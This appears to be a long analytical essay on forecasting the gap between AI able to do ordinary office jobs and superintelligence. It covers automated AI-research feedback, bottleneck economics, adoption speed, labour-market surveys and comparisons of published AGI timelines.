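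Five days after METR's report, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold after all. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, Anthropic had said that it didn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

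### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

A doubled pace doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration will sustain itself only if each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared, or about 60% of what is needed.

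Feedback of that strength could still multiply the growth of algorithmic efficiency by 1 / (1 − 0.6), or 2.5, which is at the low end of what Cotra thinks is needed to double overall progress. So METR could be right about the doubling even if the feedback can't yet sustain itself. This agreement is weak evidence, though, because the full multiplier would probably take years to build up, and METR measured only one year.

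The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure has been rising. If it is now above 15%, the feedback is self-sustaining. In a note that METR (2026) published, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. To measure the feedback better, they would need AI companies to publish how quickly their algorithms improve and how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI agents.

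### If AI research goes first

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI could take over AI research well before it can do most other office jobs. AI companies have concentrated on programming and AI research, and their models may have doubled the pace of research at one company before they could replace a payroll manager. Good's argument is usually told in a different order, with AI becoming able to do human work in general before it turns to AI research.

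Suppose the worker threshold is five doublings of software capability beyond the point at which AI research is fully automated, and superintelligence is another five doublings beyond that. As before, the first doubling takes 4 months.

| r | From automated research to the worker threshold | Interval | Interval if research becomes automatic only at the worker threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 16 months | 9 months | 16 months |
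| 0.7 | 3.3 years | 14.5 years | 3.3 years |

Automating AI research first shortens the interval if the feedback accelerates, because progress is already very fast by the time AI can do most office jobs. An AI system might cross the worker threshold inside an AI company and be most of the way to superintelligence before other employers had finished testing it. If the feedback weakens, automating research first lengthens the interval, because the fastest progress would come before the worker threshold and the remaining improvements would be the hard ones.

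Both rows are based on the assumption that software capability is what AI lacks. If Reed is right that AI lacks practice at most jobs, the doublings will help it less and less outside AI research. When it reaches the worker threshold would then depend mainly on how quickly employers let it into their firms and let it learn from what happens there.

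## What each threshold would look like in the economy

If every firm replaced its payroll manager with a superintelligence, payslips might contain fewer errors and firms would save some salaries, but national output would hardly change. Economists who saw only statistics on output, wages and employment might not notice that the new payroll managers were far smarter than the job required. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of the whole economy, because great ability at some kinds of work can't make up for a shortage of ability at others.

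### How bottlenecks hide ability

Suppose AI takes over a share a of all tasks and does them x times as productively as people did, while people do the rest as before. If the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, output relative to the starting level is

output = 1 / (a/x + (1 − a)).

For example, a property company with instant, perfect architectural drawings still has to wait for the bricklayers.

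| Share of tasks AI does | Output if x is 10 | Output if x is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | Unlimited |

If AI does 60% of tasks, output is only 15% higher with unlimited ability than with tenfold productivity. An observer would also have to know the share of tasks AI does very accurately to tell the two apart, because an AI that is ten times as productive as people at two thirds of tasks multiplies output by 2.5, exactly as much as one with unlimited ability at 60%. If AI does all tasks, output rises in proportion to AI's productivity, and the difference is obvious.

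AI that can replace white-collar workers would leave *a*, the share of work that is automated, well below 100% as long as people do the nursing, cooking and building. So would a superintelligence without robots. A superintelligence might design better robots sooner, but the visible change would then come from an increase in *a*.

The formula holds the split of tasks and labour fixed, but in practice people whose work AI takes over can move to the remaining tasks. If a is 60% and x is unlimited, everybody could work on the other 40%, which would put 2.5 times as many people on each task and raise output to 6.25 times the starting level. If x is 10, the AI's tasks would still need some people, and the best split of workers would raise output to only about 2.9 times the starting level. The two kinds of AI would then look quite different, but only after a large part of the workforce had changed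 jobs.

### When AI can do all the work

The economist Pascual Restrepo has worked out what might happen once AI can do everything. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with computing power, and distinguishes this from superintelligence. (He sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) In his model, the amount of any kind of work the economy gets done is

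X = L + Q/α,

where L is human labour, Q is the computing power devoted to the work, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labour. With AGI, α is finite for all work, including physical work and therapy. But it may be so high for some work that automating it isn't worthwhile.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds, *bottleneck* and *supplementary*. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and if it doesn't, its price rises without limit. He suggests it may include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work, which may include crafts, hospitality and the work of academic economists, can stay at a fixed amount without limiting growth or becoming extremely expensive.

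He assumes that computing power grows without limit while the number of workers doesn't. If only people did some bottleneck task, it would hold back everything else, and its value would rise until automating it paid off. The economy therefore automates all bottleneck work eventually, though it may leave some supplementary work to people. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

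Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is now total computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replicate all human work, and A is the output from each unit of computing power.

A worker earns the value of the computing power she saves. Total wages therefore stop growing at A · H, while output keeps growing with Q. If Q equals H, workers receive half of all income. If Q grows to 99 times H, they receive 1%, even though their wages haven't fallen. People who do supplementary work earn less than it would cost to automate it, because otherwise somebody would automate it.

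Restrepo argues that total wages are still at least as high as before AGI. If a representative group of workers could earn more by setting up a separate economy without AI, they would, and competition for workers would raise wages in the economy with AI. This argument is about workers as a group, so many individuals could earn less. It also assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. Workers in a separate economy would also need land and energy, and would have to compete with AI companies for them.

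The model also implies that better AI is hard to distinguish from more AI in economic statistics. Suppose AI improves so that every task needs half as much computing power. Then A doubles and H halves, so wages stay the same and the output from computing power doubles. Doubling the number of chips has exactly the same effect. An observer who counted the chips could tell that AI had become more efficient, but not whether it had become smarter than the best experts or just needed less computing power to do the same work.

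Wages could be misleading shortly before AI reaches the worker threshold. If computing power is plentiful, firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it. The remaining tasks become more valuable, and people who can do them may earn a large premium. When AI can do the last task in a job, pay for that job drops suddenly. Very high pay for payroll managers could therefore mean that AI is one task away from replacing them. If computing power is scarce, automation is gradual and wages don't jump.

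Restrepo also considers AI that does scientific research. Output then grows at (1 + 1/β) times the growth rate of computing power, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β = 1, output grows twice as fast as computing power. Growth is faster but doesn't explode, partly because Restrepo assumes that better AI doesn't speed up the growth of computing power.

### Why people might keep their jobs

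People could stay employed even if an AI were better than they were at everything. Suppose that in an hour, a copy of an AI can draft 20 contracts or settle 4 disputes with customers, while a person can draft one contract or settle one dispute. The AI could draft 5 contracts in the time it takes to settle a dispute, while a person could draft only one in the time they take. As long as a firm has more work than its AI can do, it should have people settle disputes and let the AI draft contracts.

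The person has a *comparative advantage* in settling disputes, an idea the economist David Ricardo used to explain trade between countries. Comparative advantage guarantees that people have something useful to do, but not that the work pays well. Four people settling disputes for an hour free up one hour of AI time, so an hour of one person's work is worth a quarter of what an hour of AI time costs. If AI time costs $200 an hour, the firm can pay a person up to $50 an hour. If it costs $20, the limit is $5, and managing the person might well cost more than that.

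Even $5 an hour might buy more than it does now if AI made most goods much cheaper. Restrepo's claim that total wages don't fall is about what wages can buy.

He also warns that people and AI might not divide the work neatly. When one trading partner is much larger than the other, it makes both goods, and its costs determine their prices. In an economy with enough AI, both people and AI would therefore settle disputes, and people would earn what the AI's time is worth. Normal employment figures would then be consistent with both superintelligence and AI that couldn't replace anybody.

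### How fast employers would take it up

These models describe what happens after firms have adopted AI, and adoption could take a long time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it will take decades. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building products with them, and spreading those products through the economy. A sudden advance in methods doesn't make the other two steps equally fast.

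Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. A tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because one of the signs it relied on was that a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

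They therefore don't think AGI is a milestone. On the day a company releases an AI system, nobody can know whether it will transform the economy, because that depends on products, laws and ways of working that don't exist yet. A nuclear explosion, by contrast, is unmistakable and has immediate effects. Like Togelius, they expect the threshold for AGI to keep moving as people take up new work.

Patel calls the appeal to slow diffusion "cope". He thinks firms outside programming haven't adopted AI more widely because it isn't good enough. He quotes Steven Byrnes's point that skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into an economy immediately. He thinks human-level AI would be easier to bring into a firm than a person because it could read the firm's whole chat history in minutes and learn from the firm's other AI workers. An employer would also know how good another copy of a proven AI is, which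 it can't be sure of with a new hire.

Patel's test is revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he expects firms to spend trillions on AI that could replace them. In December 2025 he wrote that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude too low. That seems to exaggerate the gap. JPMorgan estimated AI revenue at about that time to be $50 billion a year, according to Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening*. By that estimate, the gap was two or three orders of magnitude. The test also depends on price. If AI did $20 trillion worth of human work for 2% of the cost, it would bring in only $400 billion.

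The two sides are partly talking about different technologies. A firm has to reorganise around a tool, as factories did around electric motors, but a drop-in worker by definition fits into an existing job. If such a worker existed, Patel would probably be right that 40 years is too long, but adoption could still take years. Suppose firms replace people with AI only when they leave, and a fifth leave each year. Firms would have replaced about a quarter of their staff after 16 months, the interval in one of the earlier examples of accelerating AI research, and about two thirds after five years. Layoffs, or competition from new firms staffed mostly by AI, would speed this up, while legal requirements for a human professional would slow it down. Superintelligence could therefore arrive while the statistics still showed the early effects of ordinary AI workers.

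Kapoor and Narayanan point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker can misuse AI without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their original essay, accepts that economic effects may arrive gradually but denies that this makes the technology ordinary.

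Patel also suggests how the two thresholds might look different. Because the best people create so much of the value in knowledge work, he thinks the effect could be "quite explosive" once AI matches them. Firms would also notice the change sooner if the new AI earned them far more than they could save by replacing an ordinary employee.

### Great ability and little change

In July 2026, an AI model had just disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics, and Noah Smith wrote on Noahpinion that he was certain AGI or superintelligence had arrived. He discussed why such impressive AI had changed so little. People still commuted to work, employment was largely undisturbed, and productivity growth was fairly good but not amazing. Long-distance trucking, which many people had expected AI to take over early, employed slightly more people than a decade before.

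One explanation he discusses is bottlenecks. The writer Ruxandra Teslo argues that governance and other frictions hold back AI that could do much more.

The other is that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. François Chollet, a researcher who designs tests of AI, compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, further work hardly matters. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly predict that AI won't be able to forecast elections and other geopolitical events much better than trained people, because so much of the outcome is unpredictable. In chaotic systems, small errors grow very quickly. If the error in a forecast doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the useful forecast by only about 20 days.

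In the bottleneck formula, Teslo's explanation is that a is too small, while Chollet's suggests that x can't become very large in many kinds of work. One test is to look at places where a firm or government has removed a bottleneck, for example by approving building plans automatically. Output there should rise a lot if Teslo is right, and much less if Chollet is. Patel instead denies that the models are as capable as human workers.

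Smith thinks AI could raise productivity enormously even if it never became much smarter than people, because its owners can build more of it. He compares building more AI to being able to manufacture more land in any city. Such a boom wouldn't require superintelligence in the strict sense.

### Adoption and earnings

The results of surveys on AI use vary widely with the questions asked. Mint reports several surveys for the United States. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 executives in America, Britain, Germany and Australia. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a survey of business owners who had attended a Goldman Sachs training programme.

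| Group | Measure | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms, weighted by employment (late 2025) | Used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks | 11% | Mint |
| Working-age Americans (August 2025) | Use generative AI at work every day | 12.6% | Mint |
| Americans (September 2025) | Use generative AI at work | 37% | Mint |
| Firms in four countries (winter 2025–26) | Use any AI technology | 69% | @IT |
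| US small businesses in the programme (August 2026) | Use AI | 86% | The Tribune |

The first figure comes from the US Census Bureau, which has the most representative sample. In *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months of Census surveys. These shares aren't comparable with the 11%, which is weighted by employment.

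None of these shares measures how much work AI does. A firm counts as a user whether one employee asks a chatbot for a summary or AI runs the whole accounts department. Only 15% of the small businesses had fully integrated AI into their core operations, and 84% of the AI users among them said it hadn't changed the size of their workforce. In the four-country survey, over 90% of firms reported no effect on employment in the previous three years, and 89% reported none on productivity. These results are good evidence that few firms had replaced many workers by the beginning of 2026, but much weaker evidence about whether the AI available later that year could have replaced them.

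*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from firms with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller firms remained at 22%. But scaling agents somewhere in a firm is a low bar. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that no more than 12% of all the survey's respondents were doing so in any one business function.

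In ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains*, 37% of respondents saw any effect of AI on earnings, the same share as the year before. Firms may need more time to profit from agents. Competition from other firms using AI may also have forced them to pass the savings on to customers. So agents may be useful even if earnings stay flat, and a rise in earnings wouldn't show that they could hold a job.

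### More code than software

Programming provides the best evidence of a bottleneck. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Commits, or saved changes to code, rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with autonomous agents. But releases of finished software rose by only 30% (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

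The bottleneck formula would produce exactly this result if coding were about 36% of the work behind a release. Even unlimited coding ability would then raise releases by only 56%. But Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI and human effort are even worse substitutes than the formula assumes. They put the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another, at 0.25, while the formula uses 0.5. At 0.25, unlimited coding ability would raise releases by about 33%, barely more than today's tools already have. It would therefore be very hard to tell today's coding agents from a superintelligent programmer by the number of releases alone.

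This calculation uses commits to measure useful coding, but they are only a rough measure because an agent may save many small changes. It also assumes that people still do the planning, testing and approval. A drop-in AI programmer would have to do those tasks too, which would remove the bottleneck. A sharp rise in releases could therefore be an early sign of the worker threshold in programming, though it might not bring more value to users. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces but no increase in total use, perhaps because people have limited time for apps.

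### Young workers

Replacement might appear first in hiring, because firms can leave a vacancy unfilled more easily than they can dismiss someone. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs highly exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, fell by 16% between 2022 and 2025. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) reports that employment of experienced workers in such jobs was stable. In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put employment of young people in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement of workers.

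The difference between age groups is some evidence that AI had an effect, because a general slump in these occupations should have affected older workers too. But firms often cut junior hiring first in an ordinary slump. Hamel and Zanini also cite a 2026 study led by Morgan Frank, which found that hiring for entry-level jobs exposed to AI began to weaken before ChatGPT came out. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* lists other possible causes, including overhiring during the pandemic, tariffs and dependence on immigrant workers. It also warns that lasting effects of current AI would probably take years to show up in employment or productivity data.

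Even if AI caused the whole 19% gap, that wouldn't show that AI could do the young workers' jobs. Suppose ten junior programmers each spend half their time on routine code. If AI does that half, five of them can do the rest, and the firm can stop hiring juniors for a while even though its AI couldn't replace any one of them. It would be much better evidence of the worker threshold if AI also began to replace experienced workers, whose jobs depend more on judgement and on knowing the firm.

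## How the choice of threshold changes forecasts

AI could become able to do most office jobs years before employers replace many office workers, so forecasts of the two can differ. The blogger Scott Alexander forecasts them separately in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026). He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs less than 10 years after AGI arrives. Personal computers took about 20 years from becoming invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them, and he thinks AI has spread faster so far. His main reason for thinking it could take longer is regulation, though AI could speed adoption by doing much of the work of installing itself and training staff.

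Some of Alexander's readers confused AI's ability to do jobs with its adoption. One argued on Astral Codex Ten that if Alexander saw a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, he should bet on employment in knowledge work collapsing by the end of that year. Another reader multiplied Alexander's 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and his 25% chance that adoption takes less than three years, which gives a 1 in 16 chance that AI does half of these jobs by 2030. But this is correct only if the two are independent. Alexander thinks AI that improves itself could bring AGI sooner, and that superintelligence could then speed up adoption, so the chance of fast adoption is probably higher than 25% if AGI arrives by 2027. If it were 50%, the combined chance would be 1 in 8.

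### What each forecast is about

Most forecasters give a median date, by which they think an event has a 50% chance of having happened, but the events differ a lot. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has two popular questions about when AGI will arrive. In the easier one, a single system must pass a set of tests that includes a Turing test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. In the harder one, it must also assemble a model car. Neither requires the AI to be able to hold a job, and an AI without a robot body could replace most accountants and still fail the harder one.

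The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A single occupation where AI falls short could delay this by years, whereas Alexander's definition allows for exceptions. His median of 2034 and the experts' 2050 could therefore both be right. The experts' median also assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which they gave an 80% chance. Someone who held both of the experts' views would give a 40% chance of such agreement by 2050.

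Shane Legg of Google DeepMind gives a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, but this threshold requires only about the abilities of an average person.

The AI Futures Project forecasts milestones inside AI companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an *automated coder* as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition compares AI alone with people alone, so the engineers may still be very useful. Suppose the company produces 100 units of software with both, 30 with only AI and 20 with only people. By this definition it has an automated coder, but dismissing the engineers would cut its output by 70%. A *superhuman AI researcher* has to pass a similar test against a team of the world's best human researchers.

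Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe TED-AI as AI that can automate all white-collar work, although its definition is much stricter than the worker threshold. If they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%, they should put the chance that AI will be able to do ordinary office jobs by then at least as high.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast | Conditions |
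|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated coder | Medians of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland) | Progress as fast as technically feasible |
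| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes the easier set of tests | Median of August 2028 | – |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes the harder set, including robotics | Median of October 2032 | – |
| Astral Codex Ten, June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Median of 2034 | No catastrophe such as nuclear war, and no international pause |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Medians of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record) | AGI arrives before 2100 |
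| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Median of 2047 | No major disruption to science |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Full automation of labour | Median of 2116 | – |

The AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel seem to disagree about how fast AI will improve, as well as about what to call AGI. The AI Futures Project's TED-AI has to beat the top experts, while the institute's AGI only has to beat the 90th percentile. If the two groups agreed about the pace of progress, the panel should give the earlier date, but its median is about two decades later. One reason may be that the institute's definition covers "every" occupation, which is slightly stricter than TED-AI's "virtually all" tasks. The panel also answered months before METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast. But in spring, the AI Futures Project's dates were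 already much earlier than the panel's. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, from April, Kokotajlo expected an automated coder by mid-2028.

### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts' survey of thousands of AI researchers shows how much the wording of a question can matter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey's 2023 median forecasts as 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second date is 69 years after the first, but it should be no later, because occupations consist of tasks and machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every occupation.

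Sarma and colleagues explain this by saying that full automation also requires firms to deploy the machines, but both questions were about what machines could do, and respondents were told to ignore adoption. The wording is a more likely cause. "Every task" may make people think of separate pieces of work like those in GDPval, while "every occupation" may make them think of a surgeon or a judge, whose jobs include responsibilities that no task list covers.

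Forecasts also depend on the form of the question. A survey can ask for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, or for the chance that it happens by a given year. According to Sarma and colleagues, this kind of difference in framing can move the answer by 10 to 15 years for the same event. Between 2022 and 2023, the median forecast for tasks moved 13 years earlier. A change in the survey's framing between those years could easily have hidden this shift.

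### Disagreement about the same event

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead used versions of the same model to forecast when the same milestone, an automated coder, would arrive, but their medians were up to 26 months apart. Their ranges differed much more. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of arrival by April 2030, while Lifland gave a 90% chance by October 2070.

A simplified version of their model shows where such differences can come from. Let u be the factor by which AI currently speeds up programmers, U the factor at which AI counts as an automated coder, and d the time in which u − 1 doubles. The automated coder then arrives after

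d · log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a required speed-up of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months, which gives a wait of 21 months from August 2026, until May 2028. The current speed-up is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April survey, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. With 1.04, the wait would be 44 months. The choice of estimate for the current speed-up can therefore move the date by more than two and a half years.

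The team had also been unclear about what its forecasts assumed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the team's documentation implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns such as government intervention, while some members explicitly assumed no such slowdowns. They have since agreed to forecast what would happen if AI progressed as fast as technically feasible, so their dates are earlier than they would be if they also considered that governments might intervene.

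By November, METR's report had changed forecasts a lot, moving Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Different ways of extrapolating gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but many depend on the same estimate of how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not.

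### Forecasts of the interval

Few people have published forecasts of the interval itself. Alexander has, and his forecasts depend heavily on which kind of superintelligence he means. He measures all of them from the point when AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

| What happens next | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | Not given |
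| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI with its own labs and factories could advance technology by a century in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |

The genius standard is easier to meet partly because each field can have its own AI. A century of progress in a year may also require more than intelligence. Alexander points out that new technology usually comes from many people tinkering with what already exists. If each step had to spread for over a year before anyone could build on it, no AI could fit a hundred steps into one year.

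His median forecast for the genius standard is earlier than his median for adoption, so he thinks AI will probably surpass the best people before employers finish adopting AI that matches ordinary ones. He reasons that in many fields AI has gone from below a child's level to expert level within a few years, and that the remaining distance to the top is shorter. He also says that AI took only a few years in chess and Go to get from beating professionals to beating everyone. That is true of Go, but chess programs took about 16 years at their average rate of improvement. He doesn't assume that automated AI research will speed up progress, and calls its effect one of the biggest blank spots in his view.

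The AI Futures Project does build this feedback into its model. In its 2025 scenario, AI 2027, going from fully automated coding to superintelligence took about a year. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had so far been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the same step would take about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised their estimate to 75%.

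In the AI Futures Project's model, the time from automated coder to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI gets better at choosing research directions. The project reports that replacing Kokotajlo's estimate of this rate with Lifland's lengthens that time from 1 year to 1.75 years. The automated coder probably comes before the worker threshold, so the time from the worker threshold to superintelligence would be even shorter.

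Halstead also adjusted the time from automated coder to TED-AI by hand. He capped it at two, five or ten years in many simulations, because the model leaves out AI that speeds up chip production. In a quarter of them he set a minimum of six months, in case research has unavoidable delays that the model doesn't represent.

In its 2022 survey, AI Impacts asked how likely machines were to become vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of outperforming them at every task. The median answer was 60%. The question did not tell respondents to assume any feedback.

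### Why medians can't be subtracted

The interval between the two thresholds depends on which date for one is paired with which date for the other, so subtracting one median date from the other can be misleading. Suppose Ann and Ben both think that the worker threshold is equally likely to come in 2028, 2032 or 2040, and that superintelligence is equally likely to come in 2034, 2038 or 2041, but they pair these dates differently.

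| Worker threshold | Superintelligence (Ann) | Interval (Ann) | Superintelligence (Ben) | Interval (Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2034 | 6 years | 2038 | 10 years |
| 2032 | 2038 | 6 years | 2034 | 2 years |
| 2040 | 2041 | 1 year | 2041 | 1 year |

Both have medians of 2032 and 2038, which are six years apart. Ann's median interval is indeed six years, but Ben's is only two.

Ben may think that AI could cross the worker threshold in 2028 only through better access to company records, while the models are still far from superintelligence. If it takes until 2032, he thinks AI will have lacked an ability such as continual learning, which would quickly take it further once it arrived. Averages don't have this problem. For both forecasters, the average interval is four years and four months, which equals the difference between the average dates for the two thresholds. But people rarely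 publish average dates, and those who think an event might never happen don't have one.

A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* expects the automated coder somewhat earlier than Lifland does, and TED-AI somewhat later. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the commenter expects a longer interval between the two than Lifland does.

### Specifying a forecast

When Alexander's readers tried to turn his definition into a bet, they asked what counts as knowledge work, whether the 90% refers to types of job or to individual workers, what it means to replace someone, and whether to include jobs that don't exist yet. The choice between job types and workers can change the result. For example, if the ten largest of 100 job types employ half of all workers, an AI that can do the other 90 can do 90% of job types but only half of people's jobs.

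The required success rate and price also affect the forecast. If 80% time horizons are a fifth as long as 50% ones and both double every four months, requiring 80% success instead of 50% means AI reaches a given task length about nine months later. Requiring the AI to cost no more than a person can add a similar delay, as in the earlier example of falling prices.

A forecast of the worker threshold could read: "If no government limits AI training, then by the end of 2030, AI that any firm can buy will be able to do the jobs of 90% of American office workers, as those jobs were in January 2026. It will do each job for six months as well as the median person in it, with no more supervision and at no higher cost." Someone could disagree with this without first asking what it means. Changing "the median person" to "the best person" would make it a forecast of something much closer to superintelligence.

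Even a concrete prediction can be ambiguous. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* that she thought AI had clearly proved her wrong by the summer, but then found the case less clear. For her longer-term forecasts, she prefers to avoid the term AGI, and asks in Planned Obsolescence when AI systems could maintain themselves and keep making copies if every human suddenly died. She thinks AI will more likely than not be able to do this by early 2036. This threshold is much harder to misread than "most cognitive tasks", but it requires robots, power stations and chip factories that AI can run, so it is a poor guide to when AI could do office work.

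Anyone who wants to know the interval should ask forecasters for it directly, with both endpoints defined this carefully. They should ask for two estimates, one assuming that automated research greatly speeds up AI progress and one assuming that it doesn't. If a forecaster says two years with the speed-up and 15 without it, evidence like METR's assessment of Anthropic can help decide which number to plan for.
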